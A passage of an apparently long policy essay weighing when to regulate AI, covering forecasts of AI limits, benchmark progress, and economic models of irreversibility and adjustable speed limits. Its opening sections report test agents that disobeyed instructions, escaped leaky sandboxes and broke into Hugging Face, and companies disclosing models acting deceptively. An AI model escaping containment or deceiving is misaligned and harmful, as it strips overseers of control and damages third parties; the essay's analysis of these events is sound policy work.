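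### From leaky sandboxes to rules

Even if LeCun is right that the incidents were the fault of companies that didn't understand security, that would be a good reason to require better security. OpenAI decided how carefully to contain its agents, but Hugging Face suffered the break-in, and a company that doesn't bear the full cost of its mistakes will tend to spend too little on avoiding them. The law has long dealt with factories that store chemicals in leaky tanks, and it can similarly require companies to contain AI agents securely without settling how intelligent the agents are.

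LeCun's preference for regulating products but not research is hard to defend in these cases, because all the break-ins happened during testing. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a law that applied only to products would not have covered it.

One alternative is to let victims sue. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that OpenAI's management is responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and the threat of damages would give managers a reason to be careful without any new rules for AI. But victims can sue only if they know what happened and who did it. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents were involved. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Liability would therefore work much better alongside a legal duty to report.

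A sceptic can answer that the companies reported these incidents and began fixing the causes with little legal pressure. To its credit, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, but it chose the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. In September it disclosed further cases of models acting deceptively, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how many companies have looked for such cases without disclosing the results, or how many have never looked.

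The British incident gives the sceptic a better argument. AISI employs some of the most knowledgeable officials in the field, and it gave powerful agents an open connection because that had been an acceptable risk with earlier models. It admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. If those officials had written a detailed sandbox standard in 2025, it might well have permitted the same mistake. A duty to keep test agents out of other people's systems, and to report it when they get in, would have remained suitable for longer, because it doesn't depend on how the models or the sandboxes work. The duty would also have to cover everyone who tests such agents, since a law that applied only to developers would not have covered AISI.

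Requiring stricter containment may make tests less realistic, because agents that can't reach the internet can't show everything they would do with it. Companies may then know less about the models they release.

If Bengio is right about the cause, better containment only delays the problem, and the law would have to regulate training itself. He asked the Security Council for licences and compulsory liability insurance as well as incident reports. The incidents support licences much less than they support containment and reporting. They show that agents can disobey instructions and break into a real company, but the case for requiring developers to prove a model safe before they train it also depends on the claim that stronger models will do far worse.

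## How long have claimed limits and forecasts of danger lasted?

The argument that regulation is premature, like the case for licences, depends on a forecast. It holds only if AI's present weaknesses last long enough for lawmakers to wait. For years people have predicted AI's limits and dangers, and some of their forecasts were precise enough to check.

### An object on a table

In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, LeCun gave an example on Lex Fridman's podcast that was unusually easy to check. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a machine trained only on text would never learn it, even if it were a "GPT 5000".

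The prediction lasted about fourteen months, and today's chatbots answer the table question easily. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* reproduces a harder problem, in which Microsoft researchers asked an early, text-only version of GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. The model suggested laying the book flat as a base, then spreading the eggs out in a square to support the laptop.

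LeCun was probably right that few writers state the rule. But many stories describe its consequences, such as coffee spilling when somebody bumps a table, and a program that has to predict the next word in millions of stories can learn the rule from these examples.

Researchers still dispute whether a model that answers correctly understands anything. The table question is now weak evidence because so many people have written about it, and new problems like the eggs are better. Models also do poorly on dominoes and seesaws, which suggests that they have learned rough physical rules much better than how to predict exact outcomes. So LeCun's broader point, that text is a poor way to learn physics, has held up better than his example.

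On the same podcast, he was already saying that the best AI had less common sense than a house cat. He put basic physics first on the list of problems to solve, and whatever sets humans apart from other animals at "number 634". That was a reasonable research plan, but it would have been a bad forecast of the order in which machines would gain abilities, since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably tidy a kitchen.

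### Do errors compound?

LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long answers. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has some chance, e, of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004 per cent chance of being correct. LeCun made this argument on a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He noted that the formula assumes independent errors, and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

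In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether real errors are independent and impossible to recover from. For example, a model that runs its own program and sees it crash can fix the mistake.

Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes a formula in which only k of the n tokens are critical:

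P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

In a hypothetical 1,000-token answer where every token has a 1 per cent error rate, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 0.004 per cent. That chance rises to about 60 per cent if only 50 critical tokens have that error rate and the rest go wrong once in 100,000 times.

Even LeCun's formula gives less reason for pessimism than it seems to. Setting P to one half and solving for n gives a length of about 0.69/e. A model with a 1 per cent error rate therefore has even odds of completing 69 steps, one with 0.1 per cent 693 steps, and one with 0.01 per cent nearly 7,000. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to explain why small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

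Voting can reduce the error rate further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that made over a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without a mistake. Its designers split the task into tiny steps and took a vote among several attempts at each. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of nine attempts will be wrong about once in 80 million steps. Voting would fail if the attempts shared a cause of error, so the designers also discarded suspicious-looking answers.

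However, the Towers of Hanoi has a simple known solution. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy still falls quickly on long sequences of easy steps, and that bigger models make fewer mistakes per step but their mistakes still compound. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that this happens because, after one mistake, the model bases everything that follows on faulty text. LeCun identified a real weakness, but engineers have found ways around it where a computer can check the work or people can divide it into small steps. There is much less evidence that they can do so for work such as running a business, where a mistake may not show for months.

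### How quickly hard tests fell

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a list of simple problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. Given two trophies on a table and then one more, the model gave the total as five. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, a bigger model tends to solve most of the problems on such a list, critics then find slightly harder ones that supposedly require true intelligence, and the next model solves those.

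The ARC tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, are a more systematic attempt to find what AI can't do. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The first version lasted about five years. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved roughly 20 per cent of the puzzles, and the best in the 2024 contest solved 53.5 per cent. The second version is harder. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on this version in May 2025, and it treats any score below 5 per cent as noise.

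*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a set of small video games that come without instructions. The player has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal, then plan how to reach that goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, so trying actions at random earns very little. People could solve every game, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

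By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
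|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most tests to measuring what LeCun thinks AI lacks, because a player has to build a model of an unfamiliar world and plan with it. But it gives players advantages that a cat chasing a bird doesn't have. Nothing moves until the player acts, many games have an undo button, and the score ignores how long a model thinks between moves. The gap between 70 and 100 per cent shows how much the score depends on the software around a model. Because that software was adapted, the perfect score is a weaker measure of the model alone, but people who wanted to misuse a model could adapt their software too.

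The foundation warns that models can do well on ARC tests by training on very similar puzzles. When its staff checked Gemini 3 on an earlier version, they noticed the model using the test's numbering of colours, which they hadn't mentioned to it. They built the private games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones, which makes this shortcut harder but doesn't rule it out.

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning with about 2,500 short-answer, computer-marked questions on subjects from ancient languages to advanced mathematics. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 per cent on the full set. Anthropic reports 74.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two scores somewhat exaggerate the improvement, because Fable could use tools and because the test's makers kept only questions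 that leading models of the time got wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. Even so, these factors probably don't account for all of such a large rise on questions written by specialists. A high score shows that a model can answer difficult questions written by others, but not that it can choose a worthwhile question or carry out a laboratory project.

Tests like these also give a biased picture of overall progress. Their makers look for tasks that AI can't yet do but a computer can mark, and companies find these tasks the easiest to train for. Abilities that are hard to mark rarely get a famous test, so nobody notices when they fail to improve. For a similar reason, a forum comment titled *LLMs have made no progress on any of these problems* objects to treating scores as points on a line that ends at general intelligence. The objection is right, but lawmakers can still learn from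 the scores that a weakness which looked basic in March had largely gone by November.

### Limits that held and dates that passed

Several of the weaknesses LeCun lists have lasted. Robots still can't do many household chores, and models still learn almost nothing once deployed. Many researchers share his doubts about the present approach. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). Someone who holds that view could still expect a new method to produce AGI within five years.

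Forecasts of danger have also been wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. The company released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Propagandists and fraudsters did take up later models, so OpenAI was roughly right about the kind of harm but wrong about which model would cause it. The staged release was still defensible as a precaution because it did little harm.

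Predictions that AI would soon match people are much older. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recent forecasters have also missed their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists unnecessary by 2021
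- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The successful prediction was that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025. The five predictions were chosen because they were high-profile, so they can't give a reliable failure rate. A missed date may also mean only a delay. For example, AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, though later than predicted.

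Predictions about self-driving cars have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none, and his date was years too early. In January 2022 LeCun said that even millions of hours of simulated practice couldn't teach a car to drive itself properly. Self-driving cars now carry passengers on a large scale, so anyone who took his remark as a lasting limit would soon have been wrong.

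### What researchers expected

Surveys of experts avoid the problem of choosing the loudest voices, but their results depend heavily on the question.

| When asked | Who answered | What they were forecasting | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 experts | A machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
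| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | The same | About 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 2047 |
| 2026 | Over 200 experts | AI that outdoes most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports the first survey, where the median alone isn't enough to describe the answers. Half the respondents chose a year before 2040, but the average answer was 2081 because some chose dates centuries away. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) shows that the next two surveys of AI researchers gave nearly the same date as each other. The median then moved 13 years closer in a single year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

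The researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116, 69 years later than their forecast for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled timeline. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so it is difficult to know whose probabilities to trust.

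The newest of these surveys, from April and May 2026, is Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the expert's middle estimate for the date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a middle estimate of 2047.

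The "if so" makes the dates conditional on something the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. The median expert's answers therefore imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and 20 per cent by 2039.

The same panel's short-term forecasts were too cautious. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Progress in mathematics also surprised experts. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI no more than a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved about 14 years before that deadline.

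People who follow AI closely have done better, though unevenly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares results with the forecasts of 421 people. Most were fairly junior, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. They predicted a score of 40 per cent on a hard mathematics test, and the result was 40.7. They slightly overestimated coding, predicting 88 per cent against a result of 80.9. But they predicted only 62 per cent on a hacking test where the best model reached 82. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its biological and chemical risk rating to "high". OpenAI did so, though as a precaution. Those who expected machines to overtake people soonest were no more accurate than the rest.

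Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In 2023, LeCun had accused OpenAI and Google DeepMind of being "consistently over-optimistic" (The Decoder, *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*). On Todd's evidence, he was right about the direction of their error, but adding a year to their forecasts would have been more accurate over that period than distrusting them.

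The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* imagined AI speeding up its own development. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This prediction relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published in a hurry. Forecasts that move by a year or more within months may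 be responding sensibly to news, but they are too unstable for anyone to rely on a single date.

Forecasts of harm use another threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert estimate of 62 per cent that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. An event could meet that threshold without AGI and without coming close to human extinction. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half the AI researchers in a separate November survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but this is an opinion about what to do and doesn't predict a date.

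### How wide should a timeline be?

A timeline that gave weight to all these forecasts would span a very wide range of dates. Suppose someone gives the 2026 expert panel three-quarters of the weight and the AI Futures Project one-quarter, and reads the project's forecast as a 60 per cent chance of success by the end of 2028. The project's forecast alone then adds 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 percentage points, to the chance of arrival within about two years. The panel's forecast adds 0.75 × 0.6, or 45 percentage points, to the chance that AGI comes after 2050 or never. This calculation is rough, because replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than replacing most professionals, and the weights are a matter of judgement. But only extreme weights would make either the early or the late outcome negligible.

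For AI that can do nearly all non-physical work, an 80 per cent range should therefore run from about 2028 to beyond 2065. Bengio's 2023 range of 5 to 20 years ended too early. Any timeline that treats the next few years as safe because AI still has obvious gaps is also too narrow. Since 2022, experts have mostly underestimated software, which justifies moving some probability towards the early end. The record gives much less reason to do so for robots.

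The range of forecast dates should be narrower for a single dangerous capability than for AGI. Models can already break into poorly defended networks, so uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2070 hardly affects a forecast that they will be better at hacking next year. In software and mathematics, a weakness in today's AI is poor evidence that the weakness will remain in two years. A weakness in handling the physical world is better evidence, though self-driving cars show that it isn't conclusive.

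## How should timelines and irreversible harm affect when to act?

A government can safely wait for a clear sign of danger before regulating only if the warning time is at least as long as the lead time. Warning time runs from the first clear sign to the serious harm, and lead time runs from the decision to regulate until a rule works in practice. If the lead time is five years and the harm comes two years after the first sign, a government that decides to regulate as soon as it sees the sign will still have no working rule until three years after the harm. This is true whether the sign appears in 2027 or 2057.

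People who expect dangerous AI to be far off, say in 2060, have good reason to delay regulation for decades. They should still start before anyone has seen the danger, unless they also expect a long warning.

LeCun expects a clear sign before AI reaches human level, since he thinks AI will need years to match a cat and more years to match a human. His advice to wait is sound if a cat-level machine is the first clear sign and getting from there to human level takes at least as long as putting a law in place. Bengio thinks nobody can count on progress being that slow.

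Nobody has a reliable estimate of the warning time for AI. Chemists discovered uranium fission in December 1938 and the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, so the warning time was about six and a half years, even though building the atomic bomb took an enormous industrial effort. Software can move faster. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May 2026, about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Six weeks was long enough for a company to close a connection, but no legislature could have passed a law in that time. But the damage was small, so the episode doesn't show how much warning would come before a catastrophe.

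### Five years in Brussels, one in Sacramento

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. That was more than five years after the proposal and seven years after Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, while seeking to become the Commission's president.

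The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no special duties for general-purpose models, but lawmakers added them during negotiations. Those duties became enforceable three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This would probably have taken longer if lawmakers had not already been working on the Act, so even a bill that misses the main danger can shorten the time it takes to put a better rule into force.

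California was quicker. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires leading developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But legislators had already debated much of this, because Wiener had introduced a more demanding bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed. Counting both attempts, California took nearly two years.

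A rule can also be in force for some time before it works, because the regulator has to hire people who understand the reports that companies send. Governments can sometimes issue orders within days, as the US government did in June 2026 when it restricted two Anthropic models, but only under powers that a legislature has already granted.

### Why a ten-year median doesn't give ten years' notice

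Lawmakers deciding when to act need to know the chance that dangerous AI arrives before a law can be put in place, and a median forecast doesn't tell them that. Suppose the median forecast is ten years away and a law takes seven. There is an even chance that dangerous AI arrives within ten years, and part of that chance falls within the first seven, so lawmakers can't assume they have three years to spare. Two forecasts with the same median can differ widely in the chance they assign to those first seven years.

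The following example is an illustration with invented timelines. One person is 90 per cent sure that AI capable of a catastrophe will arrive in 5 to 20 years. A sceptic is 90 per cent sure that it will arrive in 7 to 90 years. Assume that both timelines are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve. Such a curve allows no negative times and leaves some chance of very late dates. If the 90 per cent range runs from a to b, the median m and the spread σ are

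m = √(a × b)  and  σ = ln(b/a) / 3.29

The chance of arrival within a lead time L is then

P(arrival within L) = Φ(ln(L/m) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The shorter timeline has a median of 10 years and the sceptic's has one of about 25. For a lead time of seven years, the formula gives about 20 per cent on the shorter timeline and 5 per cent on the sceptic's.

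A law that takes seven years to put in place can't help if the danger arrives in year four. The 20 per cent chance that the danger comes early is therefore a reason for early rules that work sooner, such as a reporting duty that takes about a year. If these rules averted a tenth of the harm when the danger came early, they would be worth up to 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, of the harm. On the sceptic's timeline, they would be worth up to 0.5 per cent.

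| Lead time of the main law | Chance of arrival first, shorter timeline | Chance of arrival first, sceptic's timeline | Worth of early rules that avert a tenth of the harm (shorter / sceptic's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.02% / 0.03% |
| 5 years | 5% | 2% | 0.5% / 0.2% |
| 7 years | 20% | 5% | 2% / 0.5% |
| 10 years | 50% | 12% | 5% / 1.2% |

With a seven-year lead time, early rules that prevented half the harm would be worth up to 10 per cent of the size of that harm on the shorter timeline and 2.5 per cent on the sceptic's. If they prevented only a hundredth of it, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.05 per cent.

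If a catastrophe would cost 100 billion euros and early rules would avert a tenth of the harm, those rules would be worth up to 2 billion euros on the shorter timeline and up to 500 million on the sceptic's. The two people would disagree about whether a rule costing 1 billion euros is worthwhile, but they would agree that a cheap reporting duty is.

With a lead time of three years, the chance is almost the same under both timelines. It is slightly higher under the sceptic's, because that timeline is much wider. So on these figures, a government that could legislate in three years instead of seven would hardly need to settle the dispute about timelines.

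Starting late also has risks. If a law takes seven years to start working and legislators put it off for two, it won't work until nine years from now. The chance that the danger arrives first then rises from 20 to 40 per cent on the shorter timeline, and from 5 to 9 per cent on the sceptic's. The sceptic has a much better case for a short delay, although even 4 percentage points would matter if the harm were large enough.

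The example leaves out a lot. Under a lognormal curve with a median of ten years, the chance of arrival in the next two years is less than one in 10,000. Giving the AI Futures Project's forecast a quarter of the weight would raise that to 15 per cent. The shorter timeline resembles the one Bengio gave in 2023, but the example counts from today. Someone who still held his 2023 forecast unchanged would now put the chance of arrival in the next seven years at about 50 per cent.

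A dangerous AI system might not cause a disaster, since people might keep it under control or have several years' warning. The cost of early rules and the months before they work also reduce their benefit. A bad early rule could even increase the harm, for example by driving development to a country with weaker safeguards. But early rules might keep helping after the main law takes effect, and officials who had already worked with the companies could write that law faster.

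### When a step can't be undone

Economists argue that people have an extra reason to keep something for now if they are unsure what it is worth, expect to learn more, and cannot restore it once it is gone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this argument to the development of wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

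Suppose the owner of a forest can clear it for farmland worth 100. The forest itself may turn out to be worth 160 or 20, with equal chances, so its expected value is 90 and clearing it looks better. But suppose the owner can learn the forest's true value by waiting a year, at a cost of 5 in lost crops. The owner will then keep the forest if it is worth 160, and clear it for farmland now worth 95 if it is worth 20. Waiting is therefore worth 127.5 on average, which is 27.5 more than clearing the forest immediately.

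Economists call that 27.5 the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to weighing costs and benefits, points out that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the uncertainty. The effect can also be small. The chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

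The argument seems to favour regulating AI. A company cannot recall a model once people around the world have copied it, and nobody can reverse mass deaths or a lasting loss of control. Password theft is easier to remedy, since the owners can change their passwords.

But rules can also be hard to undo. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that have opposite effects on when to act. If a government makes power stations install scrubbers to clean their smoke and the smoke turns out to be harmless, the money can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait. The risk that the smoke will permanently ruin lakes is a reason to act sooner.

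Both effects appear in his simplest model, where a policy is permanent and its whole cost is unrecoverable. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would recommend the policy once pollution costs society some amount θ₀ per unit each year. Because the future cost is uncertain, society should wait until it reaches a higher amount,

θ* = θ₀ × γ / (γ − 1)

where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With an interest rate of 4 per cent, no upward or downward trend in the cost of pollution, and random movements of about 20 per cent a year, γ is 2. Society should then wait until pollution costs twice as much as the ordinary comparison requires. But θ₀ itself depends on how long pollution lasts. If it never fades, θ₀ is half of what it would be if 4 per cent faded each year. In this example, permanent damage brings action forward by exactly as much as the permanent policy puts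 it off.

The case for waiting is therefore strongest against rules that are hard to reverse. A ban can break up research teams that are hard to reassemble. Officials whose jobs depend on a licensing system may resist its repeal, and so may large companies if it protects them from smaller rivals. A reporting duty is much easier to repeal, and the main loss is the staff time companies have already spent on it. Legislators can also give a rule an expiry date, although they may renew the rule out of habit.

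The value of waiting also falls as the lead time grows. The forest's owner can act on new information the day it arrives. If a law takes seven years to put in place and the danger is ten years away, work on the law would have to start by year three, so evidence that arrives in year five comes two years too late. A slow legislature therefore gains less from waiting for information than the theory suggests.

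### If time alone brings the answer

Several economists have built these ideas into models of AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. In their model, each industry uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may one day cause a disaster, after which it does more harm than good wherever it is used, and some industries cannot then switch back to the old one. The damage is greater if the new technology has become more capable.

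People learn simply because time passes without a disaster. Their estimate of the danger falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the rate at which the disaster would strike if there is one to come. In the authors' numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if it is coming, takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, μ is about 8 per cent, and after 40 years about 3 per cent.

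An industry should switch to the new technology once the gain from using it today exceeds μ × λ × η × the loss from being stuck with it after a disaster, where η is the chance of being stuck. Since μ keeps falling, industries should switch one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In the example, η is one half and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. If the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, full adoption should take about 40 years.

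If the technology's growth rate is 1.8 percentage points higher, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress makes the eventual disaster worse, so it is not necessarily a reason to adopt the technology sooner. And when a technology promises enormous long-run gains, delaying it by a few years loses only a small part of them.

Private firms would adopt the technology sooner than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until a later date can do better than having no rule. The government would restrict the technology first, while people know least about it, and relax the restrictions as confidence grows, which is the reverse of the order LeCun recommends.

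The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that a society that has barely begun to use AI learns about its dangers as quickly as one that uses it everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification because people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is fully in use, but they acknowledge that early adoption may speed up learning. They add that faster adoption could be best if rules or other measures can prevent misuse.

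### If people learn only by using it

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms come to light only when people use AI. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of use and, with probability μ, also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the scale of use, rising from zero with no use to one with full use.

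Suppose first that people can stop using AI once they discover harm. Full use is then worth trying if

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

where δ is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the expected result today, and the third is the benefit of continuing if AI proves harmless. Take invented values of 1 for b, 4 for d and 0.9 for δ. Without learning, a government should allow AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. With learning, the limit rises to about 39 per cent, because it is worth accepting an expected loss today to find out whether AI is safe.

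If nobody can reverse adoption, the results are more mixed, because the prospect of learning makes an optimistic government more cautious but can lead a mildly pessimistic one to allow more. With the same values, a government that puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent should allow AI at about 69 per cent of full scale, whereas it would have allowed full use if it had expected to learn nothing. One that puts the chance at 26 per cent should allow about 47 per cent, whereas without learning it would have allowed none.

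This weakens the argument for delay where AI's effects depend on how people respond to it. For example, researchers can't learn in a laboratory what ten years of chatbots will do to schools. This reasoning is much weaker for catastrophes, because if the first discovery of harm is itself the catastrophe, there may be no second period in which to use the lesson. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and threats to computer security, and he notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern more general AI than the kind he describes.

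In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute learned about their agents' behaviour from tests, without selling anything to the public. This suggests that a lot of learning can happen before release. But the tests also affected outsiders, so the incidents don't fit neatly with either kind of learning.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans also argues that governments should often rely on liability after harm instead of restrictions beforehand. Firms that expect to pay for damage consider even uncertain harms, while a ban may block a technology that turns out to be harmless. But the paper's model assumes that the harm is at most twice the gain from one step of innovation. A company that caused a catastrophe could go bankrupt long before paying for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it much less.

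### An adjustable speed limit

People presumably learn both by waiting and by using AI, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides over time how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more eager to scale up, because it receives an outsized share of the gains or doesn't bear all the harm.

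The proposed solution is a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts it as new evidence comes in. Below the cap, the firm faces no penalty and can scale up as slowly as it likes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adjustable cap gives the best guaranteed result for society when the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants. If a firm stops short of the cap because it has seen something worrying in private tests, society would want it to stop too, since the firm is more eager than society to continue. If the firm learns nothing useful, the cap still prevents it from going further than the regulator would. Among rules with this guarantee, the adjustable cap is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, if the technology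 has a finite number of levels.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why a tax may not be enough. Each step without a disaster can make a firm just confident enough to justify the next one, even when a regulator with the same information would stop. A tax that rises steadily with development can allow this to continue until the harm is very large, but a hard limit stops it.

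The 2026 paper doesn't say that governments should already have slowed AI down. In June 2026 its authors wrote that the 2023 call for a six-month pause "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. It did too little damage to refute their judgement, but it did show that people can learn about a danger through harm to a third party. A good outcome also doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking.

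The adjustable cap also needs a regulator with the power to adjust it. In the models of learning described here, governments respond as soon as they know more, but in practice a legislature must first pass a law creating that power, which takes time. So the result supports giving a regulator this power early, even if the first cap is so high that no company reaches it.

### When should a safety pause begin?

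Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a later and more specific decision. (Gan and Gans are different economists.) His scenario starts when AI has fully automated software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

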